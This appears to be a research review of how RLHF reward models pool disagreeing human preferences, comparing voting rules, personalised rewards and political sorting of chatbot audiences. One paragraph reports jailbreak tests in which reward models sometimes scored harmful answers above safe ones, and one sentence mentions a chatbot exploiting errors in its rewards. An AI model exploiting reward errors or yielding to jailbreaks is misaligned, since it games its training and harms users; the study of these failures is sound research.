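With three or more answers, people's choices can form patterns that no set of scores reproduces, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

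This follows from an extension of the condition σ(g) = s. At the best fit, each answer's predicted rate of winning, averaged over its opponents, equals its recorded rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted rate, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their recorded rates. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result through decades of work on ranking, including Bradley and Terry's own paper.

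An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how a reward model can rank answers differently from other rules for combining preferences. Twenty-three people rank three answers. Eight put A first, nine put B first and six put C first. In pairwise votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8, so no answer beats both of the others. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives C the highest reward and predicts that C beats B about 51% of the time, although 13 of the 23 people prefer B. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, would put C last.

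An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, a moderate answer M second and B last, while the other 40% rank B first, M second and A last. Everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher. The developer then adds C, a clumsier version of M that everyone ranks just below M.

| Answer | Borda count without C | Borda count with C |
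|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| M | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C | – | 0.33 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without C, the reward model ranks A first. With C, it ranks M first, because M wins every comparison with C, even though nobody's opinion of A, M or B has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to chatbots, whose answers often repeat the same content in slightly different words. The number of versions of M in the data may depend more on how the developer generated the answers than on what anyone thinks of them.

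The example also shows why people say the Borda count favours compromise. M, the moderate answer, wins when C is present, even though 60% of people prefer A to M. Supporters of the rule see this as protection for minorities, while critics complain that it promotes bland answers. But M did not win the three-way contest without C, so a developer cannot rely on pooling to find a compromise between two camps.

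If the developer kept only the majority's choice on each pair, A would come first whether or not C was present, because A beats every other answer 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. How the developer cleans the data can therefore change which answer wins.

Labellers who understood the rule could exploit it. In the example with C, the 60% could put A back in first place by claiming to prefer C to M. Siththaranjan's team regards such incentives to misreport preferences as a weakness of RLHF. However, an individual labeller seldom knows which answers a company will compare or how others will vote.

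Halpern and colleagues also report how much average reward can be lost by choosing the Borda winner. They assume that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a number η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in reward. When η is large, the best answer's average reward can be about η times the Borda winner's in some populations, and this ratio never grows faster than η². Some loss is unavoidable, because no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

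Pooling feedback from labellers who follow different instructions has measurable effects in real data. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models that estimate an average reward for each answer and the spread around it. The answers explained 89% of the variation in reward in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data.

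The team then tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases, compared with 52% for the model trained on helpfulness data and 25% for the pooled model. The division in this dataset comes from two sets of instructions, so the results show the effect of pooling opposed criteria but don't show that the labellers themselves disagreed.

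### Majorities that contradict one another

People's views on linked topics can each be consistent while the majority's are not. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) presents the standard example, known as the discursive dilemma, as a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant breached it (Q). Three equal groups of labellers could hold the judges' views:

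| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | yes | yes |
| Second third | yes | no | no |
| Last third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every row except the last is consistent. Two thirds of people accept P and two thirds accept Q, but only one third accept both. So a majority accepts each condition for liability, but a majority also rejects the liability that follows from them.

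Suppose that a company treats the three questions as separate yes-or-no requests, and that labellers always choose the answer they believe. The pooled reward gap in favour of "yes" is log 2, or 0.69, for P and for Q, and −0.69 for liability. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the trained model outputs "yes" 67% of the time for P, 67% for Q and 33% for liability. These probabilities are coherent, since questioning randomly chosen members of the population would give the same figures. At β = 0.1, they become 99.9%, 99.9% and 0.1%. No population with consistent beliefs could produce these figures, because if nearly everyone accepts P and nearly everyone accepts Q, nearly everyone must accept both, and therefore liability.

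If someone asks the model the three questions in separate chats at β = 1, its answers contradict one another 48% of the time, because the model draws each one independently. At β = 0.1, they contradict one another 99.7% of the time and are nearly always the majority's answers. In a single chat, the model's earlier answers would influence its later ones, which might prevent the contradiction but would make the verdict depend on the order of the questions.

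*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes how this problem arose in the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* and explains why it is a dilemma. A court can vote on the conditions and deduce the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly, and the two procedures can give opposite results. A court has to choose one procedure, but a developer who fits rewards to each request separately does not, and can end up with a model that follows both.

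As *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) reports, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure meeting a short list of natural conditions avoids such contradictions. Averaging numerical estimates can cause a similar problem, according to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026). If one expert expects 10 million workers to produce $40,000 each and another expects 20 million to produce $20,000 each, both predict a total of $400 billion. But averaging their estimates gives 15 million workers producing $30,000 each, for a total of $450 billion.

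The dilemma can arise without polarisation. Each third of the population agrees with each of the others on some questions and disagrees on the rest. If there were two camps, one answering yes-yes-yes and the other no-no-no, the larger camp would win every vote and the majority answers would be consistent. A strongly clustered population can therefore be easier to summarise without contradiction than a varied one, although the summary would leave out the smaller camp's views.

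### How feedback on one topic reaches another

The calculations so far give every answer its own freely adjustable score, but real reward models don't work this way. In the usual design, which Fang and colleagues also use, a request and an answer are represented by numbers called features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. All requests share the same weights, so feedback on one topic can change rewards on another.

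In a simple example, a reward model has three features, which respond to what an answer says about immigration, what it says about gun law, and a left-leaning tone on any subject. Subtracting the features of the right-leaning answer from those of the left-leaning answer gives (1, 0, 1) for a pair about immigration and (0, 1, 1) for a pair about gun law. The reward gap on each pair is the weighted sum of these differences.

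Suppose the weights start at zero and labellers judge only the immigration pair, with 75% choosing the left-leaning answer. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of (1, 0, 1), so the immigration and tone weights rise together while the gun law weight stays at zero. Training stops when the gap on immigration reaches 1.10, the log-odds of 75%. The weights are then (0.55, 0, 0.55), and the gap on gun law is 0.55.

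The reward model now predicts that 63% of people will choose the left-leaning answer on gun law, although nobody has judged any answers on that topic. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the trained chatbot gives that answer 99.6% of the time. Half of the gap carries over. This fraction is the overlap between the two lists of differences, (1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 1, divided by the overlap of the first list with itself, which is 2.

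Feedback on gun law would correct this, because a model with three weights and two pairs can fit both topics exactly, whatever people think about each. Carry-over is therefore most likely on topics that labellers rarely judge. It also persists when the model has too few features to treat the topics separately. Suppose tone is the only feature, 90% of the records concern immigration, and everyone who judges the gun-law pair prefers the right-leaning answer. The left-leaning answer is still preferred in 0.9 × 75% = 67.5% of all records, so the single weight is positive and the reward model favours the left-leaning answer on gun law.

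Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference, even when all the answers respond to a single request and every labeller provides complete data. Later work extends the result to richer reward models. Both results prove that such cases exist, but they don't estimate how often one would arise in practice, where developers usually train the features along with the weights.

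Shared features resemble the off-diagonal entries of the logic matrix in models of opinion, because both spread a change on one topic to another. But the logic matrix describes how people connect topics, while the features come from how a language model represents text, so a reward model could link immigration to gun law even if every labeller judged only one of them and no one's opinions on the two were related.

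If two equal camps took opposite sides on both topics with equal consistency, however, the pooled gap would be zero on each, and nothing would carry over. The pooled result spreads through shared features, but the division behind it does not. Researchers can look for this spread by withholding whole topics from training, as an experiment on politically sorted feedback has done.

### Whose opinions existing reward models favour

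Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the rewards from seven openly available reward models with the opinions of different groups of people. One source of opinions was 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. Yang used each reward model to score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the percentages of people who chose each answer. The result ranges from 0, when the two sets of percentages are as different as possible, to 1, when they are identical.

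The match depended more on the choice of reward model than on the choice of group. On PRISM, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. However, the models' rankings of which groups they matched best were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all groups were matched equally well. The models best matched people in the American South with less formal education, which is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that finished chatbots lean towards secular and self-expression values.

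One explanation is that these reward models favour such people's opinions. Another is that the measure favours groups whose answers are spread out. Suppose a reward model gives about 50% to each of two options. A group that splits 55 to 45 gets a match of 0.95, whichever side it leans towards, while a group that splits 90 to 10 gets 0.6. A reward model with no preference between the options would therefore seem closest to the most divided group. Yang reports that people with more extreme political ideologies and members of certain religious groups were among the worst matched, which fits both explanations equally well. Comparing only the order in which a reward model and a group rank the options would help to distinguish between them.

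Yang also tried telling the reward models whose opinions to represent, for example by adding a short description of a person before the question. This barely changed the results, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the description. Even if a reward model's training data contained a group's preferences, a developer could not easily recover them by naming the group.

The seven models differed widely on tests of social stereotypes. Some consistently gave a stereotyped sentence the highest reward, while others favoured stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant sentences about equally often. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) finds a more regular pattern in leading reward models, which favour anti-stereotyped text about race and religion but stereotyped text about gender and profession. Opposite biases like these can cancel out and leave an overall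 bias score near zero, much as two opposed groups can leave a reward gap near zero. Results for the same bias also varied between tests. Among five models studied in depth, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset showed the strongest gender stereotypes on another.

Yang's reward models were small, most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, and the main results come from one wording of the questions. The reward models behind today's leading chatbots may behave differently. Scores for multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to scores for the long answers chatbots usually give. Yang did not test whether chatbots trained on these rewards would adopt the same opinions.

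It is also unclear how much of a reward model's leaning comes from labellers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes some of it to the underlying language model's pretraining. Researchers could estimate the labellers' contribution by fitting separate copies of one language model to feedback from groups known to disagree. Any leaning that all the copies shared would probably come from the language model.

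## How other aggregation rules and reward models change the result

Fitting one reward to pooled choices is one of several aggregation rules developers could use. Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule an explicit step in training. A developer could have several labellers rank the same answers, then merge their rankings with a stated voting rule before fitting a reward. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict each person's ratings from information about them, use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the public, and combine those ratings. Both methods require someone to choose the rule, and that choice can reverse the result even when there are only two answers.

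### The 60/40 case under four rules

In the 60/40 case, 60% of people have a reward gap of +2, which favours answer A, and 40% have a gap of −6, which favours B. A receives 53% of the recorded choices, so pooling gives A a slightly higher reward than B.

A developer could instead add up people's reward gaps, weighting each group by its size. The total is the average gap calculated earlier, −1.2, so B wins. The two rules disagree because the size of a gap has little effect on pooled votes. Someone with a gap of −2 would choose B 88% of the time, and someone with a gap of −6 would choose it 99.75% of the time. Tripling the gap adds only 12 percentage points to that person's votes for B, but it triples their contribution to the sum. B wins under the sum whenever the minority's gap is below −3.

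Another rule maximises the expected reward of whichever group is worse off. Applying it requires each group's reward for each answer, not just the gap between the two rewards. Suppose each group's rewards are centred on zero, so that the majority gives A +1 and B −1, while the minority gives A −3 and B +3. If the model gives A with probability p, the majority's expected reward is 2p − 1 and the minority's is 3 − 6p. As p rises, the majority gains and the minority loses, so the lower of the two expected rewards is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.5, where both are 0. The model would give each answer half the time even if the minority were 1% of people, because the rule doesn't take group size into account.

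The fourth rule, a maximal lottery, picks an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other way of picking would beat it more than half the time in pairwise comparisons. With only two answers, it always picks the one with more votes. The results in the table are for training with no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Rule | Result | Do group sizes matter? | Must rewards be comparable between people? |
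|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels | A | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | A | Yes | No |
| Weighted sum | B | Yes | Yes, in scale |
| Worse-off group | A and B equally often | No | Yes, in scale and zero point |

Comparability is a strong requirement because a larger Bradley–Terry gap does not necessarily mean that someone cares more. If everyone had the same amount at stake, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and A would win.

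The worse-off rule also needs a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry model does not determine. If each group's less-liked answer counted as zero, the expected rewards would be 2p and 6(1 − p), and the AI model would give A 75% of the time. It would always give A if everyone's reward for A counted as zero, and always give B if everyone's reward for B counted as zero. Depending on the zero point, the same comparisons can therefore produce any result from always A to always B.

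Halpern and colleagues discuss another option, Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards instead of adding them. It favours an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest, although the sums are equal. In the 60/40 case, if each group's less-liked answer is worth zero to it, the product is largest when the model gives A 60% of the time. This matches the share of people who prefer A and doesn't depend on the scale of either group's rewards. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes this kind of proportionality the aim of training.

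### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The margin between two answers is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability so that the lottery's average margin against any answer, or any other lottery, is never negative.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that maximal lotteries should replace the rule implicit in ordinary RLHF. In its example, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven of the individual pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so a reward model fitted to all of them ranks red first. But three of the five people like blue best, and the maximal lottery always picks blue because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

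The lottery mixes answers only when none of them beats all the others. In the earlier example with 23 people, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7. The maximal lottery gives A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Each probability is proportional to the margin between the other two answers, which makes the lottery's average margin against every answer zero. C has the lowest probability even though it had the highest Bradley–Terry reward.

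Maximal lotteries are also less sensitive to duplicates. Adding a clumsy copy of a moderate answer changed the winner under pooling, but the maximal lottery would have chosen the majority's favourite with or without the copy. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

A language model can produce too many answers for anyone to tabulate the margins between them, so Nash learning from human feedback approximates the maximal lottery through training. The developer first fits a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Because it doesn't give each answer a separate score, it can represent majority preferences that form a cycle. The chatbot and an opponent, typically an earlier version of the chatbot, then each write an answer, and the preference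 model determines which one wins. Training adjusts the chatbot to win more often, until no other model could beat it more than half the time. This end point is the maximal lottery if there is no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

In practice, developers keep a penalty with weight τ. In the 60/40 case, with a neutral reference model, the log-odds of A after training are (0.529 − 0.5)/τ. The model gives A 57% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 81% at τ = 0.02, whereas ordinary RLHF gave 76.5% and 99.7% at the same weights. Nash learning has a smaller effect mostly because win probabilities change about a quarter as fast as log-odds near 50%. Dividing τ by four in Nash learning gives almost exactly the RLHF figures.

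Nash learning therefore does little for a minority facing a united majority. It can also harm a majority, because the preference model learns from recorded choices. In the earlier variant where the larger group's gap is +1.5, Nash learning without a penalty would always give B.

Halpern and colleagues report that, when each person gives only one comparison, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee on average reward than the maximal lottery. When η, the sharpness of people's choices, is large, the best answer's average reward is at most about η/2 times the lottery's. This guarantee still allows poor results. In the 60/40 case, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, η is 6 and the average reward is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The lottery chooses A, although B's average reward is twice as high, and this ratio of 2 is within the limit of about 3.

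### A reward with a variance

Some researchers keep a single reward model but have it estimate how much people's rewards for an answer vary. In the version Fang and colleagues study, the model gives each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s, which together describe a bell curve. The probability that A beats B is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The recorded choices determine only the ratio in the brackets, which is about 0.074 in the 60/40 case. The mean gap could be 0.074 with a combined spread of 1, or 0.74 with a combined spread of 10. Fang's team proves that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the scale of the disagreement.

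Their remedy is to collect two extra labels on single answers, such as whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose the threshold for acceptable is −1 and the threshold for good is +1. If 84% of people place an answer above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one, the bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 60% and 40% do, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

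This design works without a record of who made each choice, but it can show only that rewards are spread out. It cannot distinguish two camps from a broad range of opinion, or either of these from careless labelling. It can also get the average wrong when people are polarised. The true average gap in the 60/40 case is −1.2, but a bell-curve model that reproduces A's 53% share must give A the higher mean, because half of a bell curve lies on each side of its mean.

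The team tested the method on four public datasets containing split votes. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on one of them, MultiPref, the extra labels raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, to 80.4%, from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On a second test, PPE-P, accuracy was lower with the labels, at 58.2% compared with 59.3% for the ordinary model. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, the labels raised accuracy by 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 points on PPE-P. A variance model without the extra labels performed about as well as the ordinary model, as expected from the theory.

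For the figures above, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each answer, and the team converted its scores into the two extra labels. None of these experiments used extra labels from people. The comparison models did not receive this information, so some of the improvement may come from copying a capable judge rather than representing disagreement better. The team also trained a small chatbot against the rewards and found that the version with extra labels was less prone to exploiting errors in the rewards. A separate reward model judged those results, so they don't show whether a divided public would be more satisfied.

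### Mixtures of group rewards

A mixture model gives each group its own reward function. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses expectation-maximisation to estimate the groups and their reward functions at the same time. The method starts with several rough reward models and measures how well each one predicts each person's choices. It then refits each model to the people whose choices it predicts best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

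Finding the groups requires several choices from each person and records that link those choices to the person. If the only pair of answers were the one in the 60/40 case, everyone would have to judge it at least three times. Two judgements each would show that people differ, but they would not be enough to estimate the size of one group and the rate at which each of the two groups chooses A, which are three unknowns. One judgement from each person on each of three different pairs would also work if the same two groups divide on all three, so groups are easier to find when opinions on different topics are linked.

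The developer must also decide how many groups to look for, and the method will usually return that number even if people are spread evenly along a scale. Halpern and some of his co-authors have developed an alternative that fits a small collection of reward models whose combined votes match the recorded shares, without sorting people into groups. In the 60/40 case, models favouring A might receive 53% of the weight and models favouring B 47%. The same collection would fit the nearly indifferent population described earlier equally well.

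Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when training uses a single pooled reward instead of the group's own, and they call this an impossibility result. The bound is higher for smaller groups and for those with more distinctive preferences. In the 60/40 case, with β = 1 and a neutral reference model, the actual loss is about 2.5 for the minority and 0.4 for the majority, measured by each group's own reward after subtracting the penalty.

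After estimating the group rewards, MaxMin-RLHF trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's expected reward, minus the usual penalty. To illustrate the problem with training on a single reward, the researchers constructed two groups from film reviews, a majority that wanted positive text and a minority that wanted concise text. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it concise. The researchers then tested their method on GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter Tulu 2, and report that it served both groups better than existing methods.

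The worst-group objective has the same difficulty with zero points as the rule in the table. It is also vulnerable to errors in finding groups. If expectation-maximisation put a handful of erratic labellers in their own group, that group could have as much influence on the chatbot as everyone else combined. *MPO* (2025) describes practical limitations of both this objective and weighted sums of rewards, and proposes mixing models after training instead.

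### A personal reward for each user

Few people judge enough answers to train a reward model on their choices alone. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a shared set of features on everyone's choices and fit each person's weights on those features to that person's own choices. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

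Park and colleagues divide the estimation error into two parts. The part from the shared features shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. The part from a person's own weights shrinks only as that person makes more comparisons, and it is larger when there are more weights to estimate. A developer who recruited a million more labellers would therefore still not learn much about someone who has judged five pairs of answers. For people with too little data, Park and colleagues fit one set of weights to each cluster of similar users. This reduces chance error but treats everyone in the cluster as having the same preferences.

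Personal rewards don't need a list of groups in advance, but they require knowing which choices came from the same person. Their theoretical advantage also depends on people's weights differing in many directions, and the real data described earlier show little sign of this. If people mostly want the same things, a personal reward adds chance error without much benefit.

Carry-over between topics is a particular risk for this design. If someone has mainly judged answers about immigration, those choices will also affect the model's prediction of what they want to hear on gun law. The prediction may be right for most people who share their view on immigration but wrong for them, and they might never see an answer that would let them correct it.

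### An experiment with three separate groups

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate rewards help when groups are known to exist. They programmed 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred answers of 20–35 words, another detailed answers of 60–90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40–60 words. The raters followed these preferences 80–85% of the time. Each judged 15–18 of 20 requests, and together they produced 971 comparisons.

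The team's method, PA-RLHF, sorted raters into three clusters without information about which group each rater belonged to. It used a standard clustering program to compare raters by the average content and length of the answers they had preferred. The team then trained a simple reward model on each cluster separately. The clusters only partly matched the programmed groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

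| Group, as labelled by the researchers | One pooled reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| "Minority" 1 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Minority" 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

Separate rewards increased the share of choices predicted correctly for raters held out of training by 21 percentage points overall. They also reduced the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

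The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance, but almost any working method would have beaten the pooled model, which had learned nothing useful and did no better than guessing (50%). Holding out a quarter of the raters left about 80 test comparisons per group, so the difference between two groups' accuracies has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the narrowing of the gap could be due to chance. The groups were also equal in size, so the experiment doesn't show a majority outvoting a minority.

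The method could assign held-out raters to a cluster only from answers they had preferred, and Gopinadh and colleagues don't report whether it was then tested on those same choices. If it was, the improvement would be overstated. The team did not train a chatbot on any of the rewards.

### Choosing a whole set of positions

Rules that settle each request separately can produce contradictory positions on linked topics, as the three-judge example showed. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most work applying voting theory to AI treats the possible answers as an unstructured list. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, instead makes the outcome a set of positions, one on each issue. This set must come from a limited list of candidates, which for a language model are the combinations of positions that training could lead it to adopt.

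For yes-or-no issues, the developer repeatedly picks a random person and a random issue and records that person's view on it. The candidate set that matches the most records wins.

In the example of the judges, the majority's positions (yes to the contract, yes to the breach and no to liability) match 67% of views. If the list contains only consistent sets of positions, yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no tie at 56%. How often each question appears in the records then breaks the tie. If half of the records concern liability and a quarter concern each condition, yes-no-no and no-yes-no match 58% of views and yes-yes-yes matches 50%, so the model answers no on liability. If only a fifth of the records concern liability and the rest are split equally between the conditions, yes-yes-yes wins by 60% to 53%. The model is consistent in both cases, but its answer on liability depends on which requests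 the developer collected most often.

A limited list of candidates can also override a unanimous view, as can a reward model with too few features. If every candidate leans left on all topics or right on all topics, records about immigration can also decide the position on gun law. Qiu therefore requires the procedure to respect a unanimous view on an issue only when choosing between candidates that differ on that issue alone.

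The number of records needed depends on how flexible the list is. Qiu measures flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of issues on which the list contains every possible combination of positions. The all-left or all-right list has a VC dimension of 1, however many topics it covers, while the consistent sets in the legal example have a VC dimension of 2. The number of records needed grows slightly faster than the VC dimension, and roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved. A model with an inflexible list therefore needs little feedback to find the best set of positions on that list, but that set may represent people badly.

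Qiu's method links positions in the outcome but ignores links between people's opinions, because the share of views that a candidate agrees with depends only on the tally for each issue. In the earlier example of 100 people split evenly on immigration and gun law, the method would treat two opposed camps exactly like a population in which the two splits were independent. A camp containing 60% of people would win on every issue that divided it from the rest. Qiu proves that with three or more options per issue, no procedure can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when every combination of positions is available. This extends Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which showed that no method of ranking options by vote can satisfy several basic requirements at once.

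### Entrenched groups, false reports and random answers

Separate rewards might harden the divisions they represent. Conitzer and colleagues compare a divided public to diners who can't agree on a restaurant. Splitting up spares the minority a meal it would dislike, but it can also separate people unnecessarily, and some bodies, such as a national government, may need one system for everyone. Halpern and colleagues add that personal rewards may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think, and some researchers have therefore called for limits on personalisation.

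A developer who estimates a separate reward for each group can still train one chatbot for everyone by combining the estimates under a stated rule. Critics could then see how much weight each group had, but the developer would have to decide whether the groups' rewards are comparable.

People might also misreport their preferences once they know the rule. Conitzer and colleagues describe someone who would honestly rate an answer 3 out of 10 and expects two other people to rate it 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to the 3 this person wants. The median is 6 in both cases, so this person would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used.

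A weighted sum of Bradley–Terry rewards would be easy to manipulate because people could exaggerate their preferences by choosing more consistently. In the 60/40 case, the majority could make A win by choosing it just over 98% of the time instead of 88%, which would raise the majority's estimated reward gap above 4. Under a worst-group rule, a few people could gain a large influence by giving similar answers so that they look like a separate group, and one person with several accounts could try the same thing.

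Park and colleagues propose charging labellers so that honesty is their best strategy, much as some auctions make honest bids the best ones. Each labeller reports percentages showing how strongly they favour each answer, and the charge depends on the reports. The proof assumes that labellers weigh the money against their wish for the combined percentages to be close to their own. It may not hold for activists who would gladly pay to change a chatbot's answers on abortion. Keeping the aggregation rule secret could also reduce manipulation, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, but it would conflict with the aim of making aggregation transparent.

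One objection to random choice is that it may satisfy nobody. If a model gives A and B equally often, everyone gets the answer they like less half of the time, and someone who asks twice may get contradictory advice. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for randomness on controversial questions, because always giving the same answer would leave out one side's considerations every time. That defence is stronger across many conversations than for a person who asks only once.

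Offering several answers avoids some of this difficulty. In the 60/40 case, a chatbot that showed both A and B would let everyone take the one they preferred. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a model offering k answers can win k/(k + 1) of the time against any model that offers one, if people choose their favourite from the k answers. That is 67% for two answers and 80% for four. Drawing several answers from a model trained by Nash learning would not achieve this, since in the 60/40 case they could all be A.

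Showing several answers is practical for advice or opinion, but not when an AI model must act on someone's behalf and can do only one thing. It also preserves mistakes along with minority views. If a tenth of labellers had wrongly chosen "Jacob Zuma" as the president of South Africa, a proportional rule would repeat the error in a tenth of conversations, while a maximal lottery never would. A developer who wants to protect minorities on some questions and outvote mistakes on others therefore needs a way to tell the two kinds of question apart, which none of these rules provides.

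## How separate audiences can push models apart

The aggregation rules above assume that one developer collects feedback from everyone. In practice, people choose among several companies' chatbots, and a company that trains on its users' reactions learns only from people who chose its chatbot. Different companies' models could therefore end up giving conflicting answers.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, which Petter Törnberg and colleagues published in September 2026, argues that a three-step loop can push models apart. People with different politics choose different models. Each model learns from its own audience, so the models diverge. Users then notice the differences and choose accordingly, which makes the next round of feedback more one-sided. The team calls this the "centrifugal alignment spiral".

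Separate audiences might not push models apart. People may choose models more for price or quality than for politics, training may change a model's answers only on the questions people judged, and companies can balance their feedback before using it.

### Who chooses which model

The evidence for the first part comes from a companion working paper by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, as reported by Törnberg and colleagues. In the paper's experiment, 1,884 people in the United States judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid them for accuracy. The experiment varied whether participants saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether they began with political or general knowledge questions.

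Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one, which paid for accuracy, so the payment didn't stop people from sorting by politics. But even with a 20-point gap, two equally popular models sharing a market split evenly between the parties would each draw about 60% of their users from one party and 40% from the other.

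Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they picked among the four at random. The values Törnberg's team derives for its simulation imply a return rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. Brand loyalty could explain some of these returns, but people also returned to models whose names they didn't know, perhaps because they thought those models were better.

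Sorting also occurs outside experiments. On X, where people can ask either Grok or Perplexity to check a post, those who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated, while on 13.6% one rated a claim true and the other rated it false.

### Training two copies on opposed feedback

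Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from an audience with the reverse split. They did this with three openly available models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, which range from about 1.5 billion to 20 billion parameters.

The feedback in this experiment came from simulated users, which the team built from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that includes the answers of Democrats and Republicans. For each of the 500 training questions that divided the parties most, the untrained model wrote eight answers, each selecting one of the listed options. Fifty simulated users then supplied up to one comparison each. Simulated Democrats and Republicans preferred an answer whose option had the most support in their own party to one whose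 option had the least.

This makes each simulated party more united than the real one. If 55% of Republicans chose one of two options in the survey, every simulated Republican would prefer it, just as if 95% had chosen it. The team then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model.

The test used the 160 most divisive questions from a set of 231 survey questions, none of the 160 used in training. The prompts gave no information about the user's politics. The simplest measure, choice divergence, is the share of questions on which the two copies of each model chose different options. Averaged over five runs, it was 40.9% for Qwen, 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral.

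Two copies could differ without either becoming more partisan, so the team also measured political direction. Each option gets a score equal to its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans. An option chosen by 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans scores +0.4, and one with the reverse support scores −0.4. The directional gap would be 0.8 if the copy trained mostly on Democrats chose the first option and the other copy chose the second, and zero if both chose the same option.

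The average gap was in the expected direction in all five runs for all three models. If training had no political effect, any one model would show this result by chance about 3% of the time. However, the values that the team carries over to its simulation imply an average gap of only about 0.02 to 0.05 under the training used for the main results. Many of the changed answers must therefore have gone against the expected direction, or moved between options with similar partisan support.

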